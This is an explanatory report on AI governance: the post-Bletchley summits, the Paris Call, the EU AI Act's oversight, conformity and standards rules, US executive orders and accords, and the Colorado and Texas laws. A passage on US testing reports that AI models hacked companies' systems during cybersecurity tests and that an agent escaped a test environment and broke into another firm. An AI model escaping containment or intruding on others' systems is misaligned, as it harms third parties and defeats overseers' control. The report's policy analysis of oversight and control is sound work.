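Governments continued to meet after Bletchley Park, at the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. These summits covered a wider range of subjects, and their titles no longer included the word "safety".

| Text | Who agreed | Notable absences | What it adds on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China | Treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals |
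| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | An ambition to develop shared risk thresholds |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | US, UK | Safe and trustworthy AI as one aim among several |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | | Secure and trustworthy AI, with voluntary initiatives |
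| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 governments on the Dutch list | US, China | Shutdown mechanisms, shared evaluation results, incident alerts |

The leaders' text, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), explicitly builds on Bletchley Park. The ministers went further the next day. According to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, they wanted to identify when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks", such as helping someone acquire a chemical weapon or evading human oversight. They aimed to have proposals for shared thresholds ready before the Paris summit.

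The main weakness of the companies' commitments is that each company sets its own thresholds. Common thresholds would have dealt with this, but the governments arrived in Paris without them, and the mood had changed. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and warned against excessive regulation. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted that speakers stressed the benefits of AI over its risks, which raised doubts about the Seoul goals just as the companies' policies were due.

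The Paris statement called for AI to be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The refusal was odd for the country that had started the summits, but its complaint had some substance, since the statement listed many good qualities but made very few specific demands.

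A year later in New Delhi, the US and China both endorsed a declaration calling for secure, trustworthy and robust AI. The agreement was wider than the one reached at Bletchley Park, but it relied on voluntary initiatives and set no limits on what developers could release. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a paper on international co-operation, likewise describes the results of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits as voluntary.

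### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on a Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists as backers six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Sakana AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Hugging Face, Domyn and Black Forest Labs). Four civil society groups also backed it.

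The declaration remained open to others. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the total to nine governments, but left out Sakana AI. Only five of the nine had been among the 28 countries at Bletchley Park. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part but did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), and neither did China, Google or Meta.

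In the text, the signatories name the Seoul commitments among the efforts that prepared the ground. They make three main promises:

- **Evaluation:** Governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a public repository.
- **Responsibility:** Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
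- **Information sharing:** The signatories will share alerts about serious incidents, and governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The shutdown promise is the clearest advance on the Bletchley texts. It covers models that companies use only internally, which customers and outside testers may never see. It is also fairly easy to check, since an inspector could ask a company to stop a training run and time how long that takes.

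The companies were much more guarded about outside testing. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under this wording, a developer that already gives an institute access can carry on as before, and one that gives none can continue to give none if it judges that testing would not be appropriate. Developers still decide whether to allow outside testing, three years after governments and companies first discussed testing at Bletchley Park.

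The signatories also promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities establish or recognise. The effect of this promise depends on whether a country has such standards, since without them a developer would have nothing to comply with. Stanciuc notes that the Call contains no shared risk limits, which ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by February 2025. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the declaration lacks teeth.

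The Call sets no deadlines for any of this, so if the public repository is still empty in 2030, the signatories could still say they are working on it. The Seoul commitments were no more binding, but they had a deadline, so METR could publish the names of the six companies that missed it.

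## How does the European Union turn principles into enforceable requirements?

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators can fine companies and take products off the market, whereas companies that break the promises they made in Seoul or Paris risk little more than criticism. The Act gives legal force to much of what the EU's expert group recommended in its 2019 ethics guidelines. But it states most of its requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to European standards, which are years late. Largely for that reason, the duties on high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

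### From the ethics guidelines to the AI Act

After the expert group presented its guidelines in April 2019, the European Commission considered how far existing law covered the seven requirements. In a White Paper of February 2020, it concluded that several of them had a basis in law, but that in many industries no rule specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. It suggested new requirements for high-risk uses only. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a compromise in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

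In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), lawmakers recall the guidelines and describe the seven requirements as non-binding principles. The binding versions are in the articles, and most of them apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups:

- **Listed uses (Annex III):** biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.
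- **Regulated products (Annex I):** medical devices, lifts, toys and other products that already need safety checks, if AI is a safety component or is itself the product.

A company can decide that a system in a listed area is exempt, for instance because it only sorts files. The company must then document its reasons and register the system. The exemption never covers tools that profile people, such as a hiring tool that scores applicants.

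Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, contains the definitions that determine which obligations apply to whom. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. For example, the supplier of a hiring tool is a provider, and an employer that buys it is a deployer.

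| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Main duties for high-risk systems | What lawmakers dropped or narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can oversee the system (Article 14), and the deployer assigns competent staff to do so (Article 26) | People's own informed choices, which now depend mainly on bans on manipulation and a right to an explanation |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | No minimum levels |
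| Privacy and data governance | Quality of training, validation and testing data (Article 10) | Privacy stays in data protection law |
| Transparency | Documentation, logs and instructions (Articles 11 to 13) | Most of the information goes to deployers and authorities |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checking data for bias (Article 10); accessibility (Article 16) | No limit on unequal results; consulting the people affected is voluntary |
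| Societal and environmental well-being | No specific duty | Voluntary codes of conduct, apart from reports of serious environmental harm |
| Accountability | Quality management (Article 17), conformity assessment (Article 43), monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | No outside audit for most listed uses; no right to compensation |

Some of this narrowing makes sense, because the EU already had a strict data protection law that a second set of privacy rules could have contradicted. Dropping the environmental requirement is harder to defend on those grounds, because the Act does not even require providers of high-risk systems to measure how much energy those systems use.

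Redress also became weaker. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the articles under which anyone who suspects a breach may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products. The authority must take complaints into account when it plans its work, but the Act does not compensate a rejected applicant. The Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

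Another gap concerns the fundamental rights impact assessment, the duty in the Act closest to the spirit of the guidelines. Public bodies must carry one out before using most listed systems, as must banks that score borrowers and companies that price life or health insurance. A private employer using a hiring tool does not have to. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* also omits the assessment from its list of finable duties, so any penalty for skipping it generally depends on national law.

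To find out whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, a company needs to know which applicants belong to it, but data protection law restricts the use of such data. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets deployers as well as providers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, such as synthetic data, would not work, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. The new article does not require deployers to make these checks.

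### Human oversight, from guideline to fine

Suppose the hiring tool's supplier has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion and launches a new version in 2028, after the duties take effect. The tool shows recruiters only the applicants it has shortlisted, so they can turn down someone it chose but cannot reconsider anyone it rejected.

The expert group's guideline was that someone should be able to intervene in a system's operation or decide not to use it. The supplier could claim to meet this guideline because recruiters do intervene, and nobody would be responsible for challenging that claim.

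**The article.** The Act is more exact. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a page that reproduces the current text, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
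- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

The hiring tool fails on the fourth point because a recruiter cannot reverse a rejection that the screen never shows. The supplier would have a weak argument that showing every rejection is disproportionate, since wrongful rejection is the main harm the tool can do to an applicant.

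The article calls for oversight by "natural persons", so a second program that monitors the first is not enough by itself. According to the part of the preamble reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a system should also, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it cannot override. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities need not follow this rule where the law considers it disproportionate.

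A supplier can build oversight into the product or tell the customer how to arrange it. In this case it could add a page of rejected applicants and instruct employers to review them. Whether that helps depends on how the employer runs the review. A recruiter with an hour to check 200 rejections has 18 seconds for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them. The Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't specify how much time they need.

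CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are still preparing a harmonised standard on human oversight. A useful standard might require providers to test the overseers as well as the software. For example, a tester could plant 50 plainly wrong rejections among 1,000 and count how many the recruiters reverse. If they reversed only five, the page of rejected applicants would offer very little protection. Until a standard exists, the supplier has to work out for itself what "effectively" means.

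The supplier then carries out a conformity assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in seven of the eight listed areas, including employment, do this themselves without any outside body. Under the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, they must verify that their quality management system meets the Act, examine the technical documentation against the requirements, and verify that the system's design and development match that documentation. A supplier that misread Article 14 when designing the tool will probably misread it again during this assessment. After the assessment, the supplier signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on its product.

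In the remaining area, biometrics, a provider can assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules written by the Commission). Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved. The lack of standards therefore makes the procedure stricter for face recognition, but not for hiring. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas if self-assessment proves ineffective and there are enough assessors.

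The first independent check on the hiring tool may come only after it is on sale, through market surveillance. If a rejected applicant complains, the national authority can ask the supplier for its documentation, inspect the company, have the tool tested and, if necessary, demand the source code. Once it finds that recruiters have no access to rejected applications, it can order the supplier to correct or withdraw the tool.

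Since July 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had sole responsibility for most AI systems whose supplier also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Parliament and Council gave it power to enter business premises, copy records and make a company's promises legally binding. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will.

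The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover to make it cooperate. The supplier in this example has an average turnover of about €5.5 million a day, so the penalty could reach roughly €274,000 for each day of delay.

A provider that fails to meet Article 14 breaches its general duties under Article 16. The maximum fine for this is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a provider with an annual turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million.

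| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of turnover | Maximum for a company with €2 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using or selling AI for a banned practice | €35 million | 7% | €140 million |
| Breaking most duties of providers and deployers, including human oversight | €15 million | 3% | €60 million |
| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million | 1% | €20 million |

The 2026 amendment kept these figures but lowered the limit for small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise but are still fairly small. The *lower* figure now applies to them, as it already did to smaller firms, except for banned practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €120 million could previously have been fined up to €15 million for poor oversight, but now risks at most €3.6 million.

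The supplier would probably not pay the full €60 million for a first offence that it quickly corrected. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether it was intentional and how much the supplier cooperated. Each country decides whether and how much its authorities can fine public bodies, so a benefits office with equally poor oversight might not be fined.

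### Why the Act depends on standards

Since 1985, lawmakers have set "essential requirements" in EU product laws, and standards bodies have supplied the technical detail. This arrangement is practical for AI because acceptable error rates differ between uses, and Parliament could not amend the law each time testing methods improved.

The presumption of conformity gives companies a strong reason to use the standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. The presumption applies only to what a standard covers, and an authority can still rebut it.

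With no standard on oversight, the hiring tool's supplier has to justify its own method to the authority. If it had followed a harmonised standard that covered reviewing rejections, the authority would have to prove that the tool was still in breach. A weak standard could therefore make it harder for the authority to act against an inadequate product.

Before a standard has this effect, it goes through several steps:

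1. The Commission sends a formal request to the standards bodies.
2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, known as JTC 21, drafts the standard. Experts join through their national standards bodies, which also vote on it.
3. The Commission checks the result against the Act.
4. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements.

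A company that follows a standard published by CEN and CENELEC cannot rely on the presumption of conformity until the Official Journal cites that standard, though the company may well meet the legal requirements before then.

The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before lawmakers had agreed on the AI Act. The request covered ten areas: risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then a later one of August 2025. Meanwhile, the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final law.

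CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286, a standard on quality management, in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reported its publication the following month. The Official Journal has since cited the standard. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026 through a Commission decision. By then, nearly three and a half years after the request, the other nine areas had no published standard of their own.

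EN 18286 sets requirements for how a provider organises its work so that its systems comply. According to CEN-CENELEC, it also covers measures for human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. But a company can follow an orderly procedure for designing oversight and still build a screen that hides every rejected applicant from the person reviewing the system's decisions. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not a substitute for EN 18286, because the European Commission considers that the international standard's goals and definitions do not match the AI Act's.

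Article 40, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, grants high-risk systems a presumption of conformity only with the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on such systems, but the quality management duty is in Section 3. Lawmakers wrote the 2026 amendment as if standards could give a presumption for both sections, and regulators will probably accept that reading. Still, a careful provider would not treat EN 18286 as a complete legal defence.

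### Can standards bodies settle questions about rights?

Critics object that the Act leaves standards bodies to decide matters that belong to elected lawmakers. For example, a standard on bias could set a minimum ratio between women's and men's shortlisting rates, which would determine whether the hiring tool passes with its ratio of 0.70. Engineers can measure the ratio, but they cannot determine by measurement how much inequality a society should accept. If the standard set no minimum, the decision would return to the company.

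Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public cannot find out whom the experts work for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the committees' minutes, and to improve the balance of interests. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing some of them.

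The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025. In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check every standard before citing it. Seven of its officials were following the committee's work as observers, and about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But the Commission described standardisation as a private activity based on consensus, and said it may not interfere with the technical content. It had also told the complainant that the department concerned held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Officials who do not know who employs the experts will find it hard to judge whether the committee is balanced.

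Defenders of the system have a better answer on substance, because lawmakers have already decided which rights the Act protects and a standard cannot repeal them. The presumption covers only the AI Act, so a woman the tool rejected could still sue under equality law even if the supplier had followed every clause of the standard. The Commission can refuse to cite a poor standard, and Parliament or a member state can object after it cites one. Under Article 41, the Commission can also write common specifications if, for example, the standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. Consumers also have some say, since CEN-CENELEC reports that ANEC, a European consumer organisation, worked on EN 18286 from the start.

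These safeguards should work against a standard that contradicts the Act, but they are much less useful against a vague one, because the Act sets no acceptable ratio for the Commission to compare it with. Standards could reasonably settle how a provider measures and reports differences between groups, while legislators and courts settle how large a difference is lawful. The supplier would then have to disclose the 0.70 in a standard form, but could not cite the standard as proof that 0.70 was fair.

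### What the 2026 amendment postponed

Accounts of when the EU adopted the amendment differ because several institutions acted in turn. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

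| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring; a duty to improve staff's understanding of AI, which the amendment has since softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people about AI and to mark or label AI-generated content; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
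| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of content from generators already on sale in August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, previously due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products, previously due on 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

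The amendment delayed the high-risk rules but left the transparency duties in place, and lawyers at COBALT warned clients not to overlook those duties. The amendment also tightened the law by adding the bans that took effect in December 2026.

A postponement can become permanent for systems already on sale, because the high-risk duties will apply to an older system only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. According to the European Parliament and Council, a system's age is determined by when the provider first sold or put into service a unit of that type and model. If the supplier launches its hiring tool in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, it can still sell the tool to private employers in 2029 without meeting Article 14. A competitor that launches an identical product in January 2028 has to comply. Most software changes often enough to lose this exemption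 eventually, but the rule gives companies some reason not to improve old products.

### Needed time or retreat?

The case for the delay rests on the missing standards. When the European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, it said its consultations had revealed problems that could jeopardise key parts of the Act. The final regulation cites late standards and other guidance, and member states' slow progress in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Both problems were real, and on 2 August 2026 the Official Journal had not cited a single standard under the Act. Without standards, large companies could have paid lawyers to interpret each article, but a start-up might have spent its money on a method that did not meet the eventual standard.

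Digital rights groups and trade unions, by contrast, called the Commission's proposal a rollback of protections. They are right that standards are voluntary. Article 14 was clear enough in 2024 for a supplier to understand that recruiters need to see a tool's decisions in order to reverse them. The delay also covers duties that hardly need a standard, such as an employer's duty to put competent people in charge of oversight. Applicants whom a tool wrongly rejects before December 2027 will lack these protections because other people missed their deadlines.

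On the evidence, some delay was necessary, but this one was broader than it had to be. Lawmakers could have postponed only the requirements that depend on technical tests, such as accuracy and robustness, and let the simpler duties begin on time. The lack of regulators would have weakened enforcement at first, but many companies would have complied anyway to avoid trouble later.

Parliament and the Council tightened one part of the proposal. The Commission wanted the duties to start some months after it confirmed that enough support was available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Lawmakers made those the fixed start dates, so companies can plan for them and late standards alone cannot postpone the duties again. If the standard on oversight is still missing in December 2027, providers will have to comply without it unless the EU passes another amendment.

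### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2025, their providers have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, meaning it could cause serious harm on a large scale.

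If a model poses such a risk, its provider must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft or attack. These duties resemble what governments discussed at Bletchley Park, but the Act sets a threshold, which the declaration did not. The law presumes that a model has the capabilities in question if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

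A common estimate of training computation is 6 × the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) × the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learned from. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold.

A model twice the size, trained on the same data, would exceed the threshold at 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Training computation is a crude measure because better training methods can produce a more capable model with less of it. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model poses none.

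Harmonised standards for these models do not exist yet. In July 2025 independent experts working for the Commission completed a voluntary Code of Practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter turns several of the Seoul commitments into more detailed obligations. Signatories write a safety framework, set criteria for accepting risk and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

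The code does not give a presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament and Council say expressly in the preamble to the 2026 amendment, where they describe the legal effect of such codes as limited. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate to show that they meet their duties. In a dispute over testing, if a developer had followed a harmonised standard, the Commission would start by assuming that its tests were sufficient and would have to prove otherwise. A developer that had signed the code could use it to argue that its tests were sufficient, but the Commission would not have to start from that assumption.

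Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories but must show compliance by other means. The Commission can fine any provider, up to the same maximum as for poor human oversight, so a company cannot avoid these duties by refusing to sign, as it could with the Seoul commitments.

The duties apply only to models that a provider places on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's text shows that the Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. A laboratory that keeps its strongest model for its own research may therefore have no duties for that model under the Act. The companies that signed the Paris Call promised to be able to shut down such internal models, but nobody can fine them for breaking that promise.

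## How far have other governments made their principles binding?

Outside the European Union, most binding rules on AI require companies to disclose information, and few set a level of safety or fairness that a system must reach. The US federal government relies mainly on developers' promises, though several states have passed laws. South Korea has a comprehensive law with small fines, and China has detailed rules for chatbots and similar public services. Britain leaves existing regulators to apply its principles.

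In 2023 the OECD grouped Britain, the US, Israel and China together as countries with non-binding principles that left enforcement to sector regulators. This was already a poor description of China, where rules on recommendation algorithms had applied since March 2022. The four countries' approaches have diverged further since then.

### US executive orders

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". An executive order instructs federal agencies and can bind companies only where Congress has given the president that power. To bind AI developers, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence. Developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI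 Act, had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests.

The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not completed them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The duty to report had lasted less than 15 months. NIST's voluntary framework survived, partly because Congress had asked for it by statute, whereas the reporting duty depended on an executive order that a new president could revoke.

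Trump also replaced the rules for the government's own use of AI. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply and must stop using a system that falls short, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

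These rules are stricter than anything the federal government asks of private companies. A federal benefits office that used a language model to read applicants' incomes would probably have to test it on real forms and let claimants challenge mistakes. But the agencies largely oversee their own compliance, and a memorandum of this kind doesn't give claimants the right to sue if they are wrongly refused benefits.

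Federal contracts can also make a principle binding on suppliers. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these terms, the supplier must pay the cost of taking the model out of service.

### Secret tests and a "morally binding" accord

The Trump administration chose voluntary testing for the most capable models. Lewis Brisbois, a law firm, describes Trump's order of 2 June 2026 as a marked departure for an administration that had resisted anything that might slow innovation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set the threshold at which a model counts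 as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government early access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Days earlier, two developers had disclosed incidents of the kind the tests are meant to anticipate. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that Anthropic's models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that an OpenAI agent had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

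The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, CBS News reported, though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for the framework's release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

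Some secrecy is justified, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to do badly on them, and attackers might learn something from a detailed test of hacking ability. But a smaller company that has not seen the thresholds cannot tell whether its next model is covered, and the public does not know which developers took part. The government could publish the procedure and the names of the participants and keep the test questions secret, as examination boards do.

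*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models were less capable than the best American products, and Chinese developers would probably not have sent theirs to the National Security Agency. But testing before release is especially valuable for an open model, because its developer cannot recall the downloaded copies if someone later finds a dangerous ability.

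On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a broader agreement, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) identifies as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the Seoul commitments, did not sign the accord. The companies that signed promised to set up internal controls on their models, hire an independent external auditor to assess the controls, and have a board committee review the findings.

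Trump called the White House's safety accord with major AI developers "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism in it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) add that the companies were already taking, or had previously promised, some of the steps (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text of the accord does leave room for lawmakers to make the steps compulsory later.

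The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed on some with a White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
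- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

Outsiders can check most of these steps, so the accord is now more specific than the Paris Call. But it sets no deadline for auditors to finish. The standards also come a month after the auditor. Each company writes its own, so it could pass its audit with weak standards, as with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

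Government oversight has become less independent too. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the same office negotiates with the companies and hears their test results first, it may be tempted to play down bad ones.

Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. Liability may come first. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in, under the state's computer access and fraud law. Nobody can enforce the accord, but a court in a negligence case might treat it as evidence of what a careful developer does, and a company that had skipped its audit would then have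 to explain why.

### Colorado and Texas: what following NIST is worth in court

A state can give the NIST framework legal effect by referring to it in a statute. The best-known attempt, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), never took effect. It would have required organisations using high-risk systems, such as employers with hiring tools, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and to run a risk management programme. The programme would have had to be reasonable given the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework, as well as the organisation's size and the sensitivity of its data.

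An employer that met these and the section's other duties would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the state's attorney general would have had to prove the opposite. The EU's presumption of conformity is similar, but the EU commissions standards to fit its law, whereas Colorado borrowed documents written for general use. Since NIST lets organisations set their own limits, an employer that accepted a ratio of 0.65 between women's and men's shortlisting rates could have argued that its programme was reasonable. Colorado partly addressed this by adding duties that NIST does not impose. Most employers would have had to assess the tool's impact every year, and all would have had to notify the attorney general within 90 days of finding discrimination.

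The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026. Then xAI sued to block it, and the attorney general said he would not enforce it while a replacement was on the way, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that lawmakers removed the duty of care, the risk management programme, the annual impact assessments and every reference to algorithmic discrimination, which they left to existing law. Lawmakers also removed the legal defences, so following NIST guidance no longer gives a company formal protection under Colorado's AI law.

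The new law applies to technology that materially influences decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans and public benefits. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out the duties. In the case of the hiring tool:

- The supplier gives the employer documentation on the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations, with instructions for human review.
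- The employer tells applicants that it uses the tool.
- Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer explains the tool's role in plain language.
- The applicant can ask for the personal data the tool used, correct mistakes in it, and request a meaningful human review.

This does a great deal for someone the tool rejected because of a wrong date in her file, and more than the Bletchley Declaration did. The law does much less about the gap between women's and men's shortlisting rates in the earlier example, because each woman sees only her own rejection and the employer no longer has to compare the rates.

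Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Under Colorado's consumer protection law, each affected consumer counts as a separate violation. An employer that told none of its 1,095 rejected applicants about the tool could therefore, in theory, owe up to $21.9 million. But until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

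The duties begin on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays them. The attorney general must adopt rules on the explanations by the same day. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists a 26 October 2026 deadline for comments on the draft, which leaves companies little time to adapt to the final version.

Texas, by contrast, has kept a defence based on NIST guidance. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans a short list of deliberate abuses, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. According to Haynes Boone, the attorney general enforces the act, and companies have 60 days to cure an alleged violation. Greenberg Traurig reports penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, and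 up to $40,000 a day for a continuing one.

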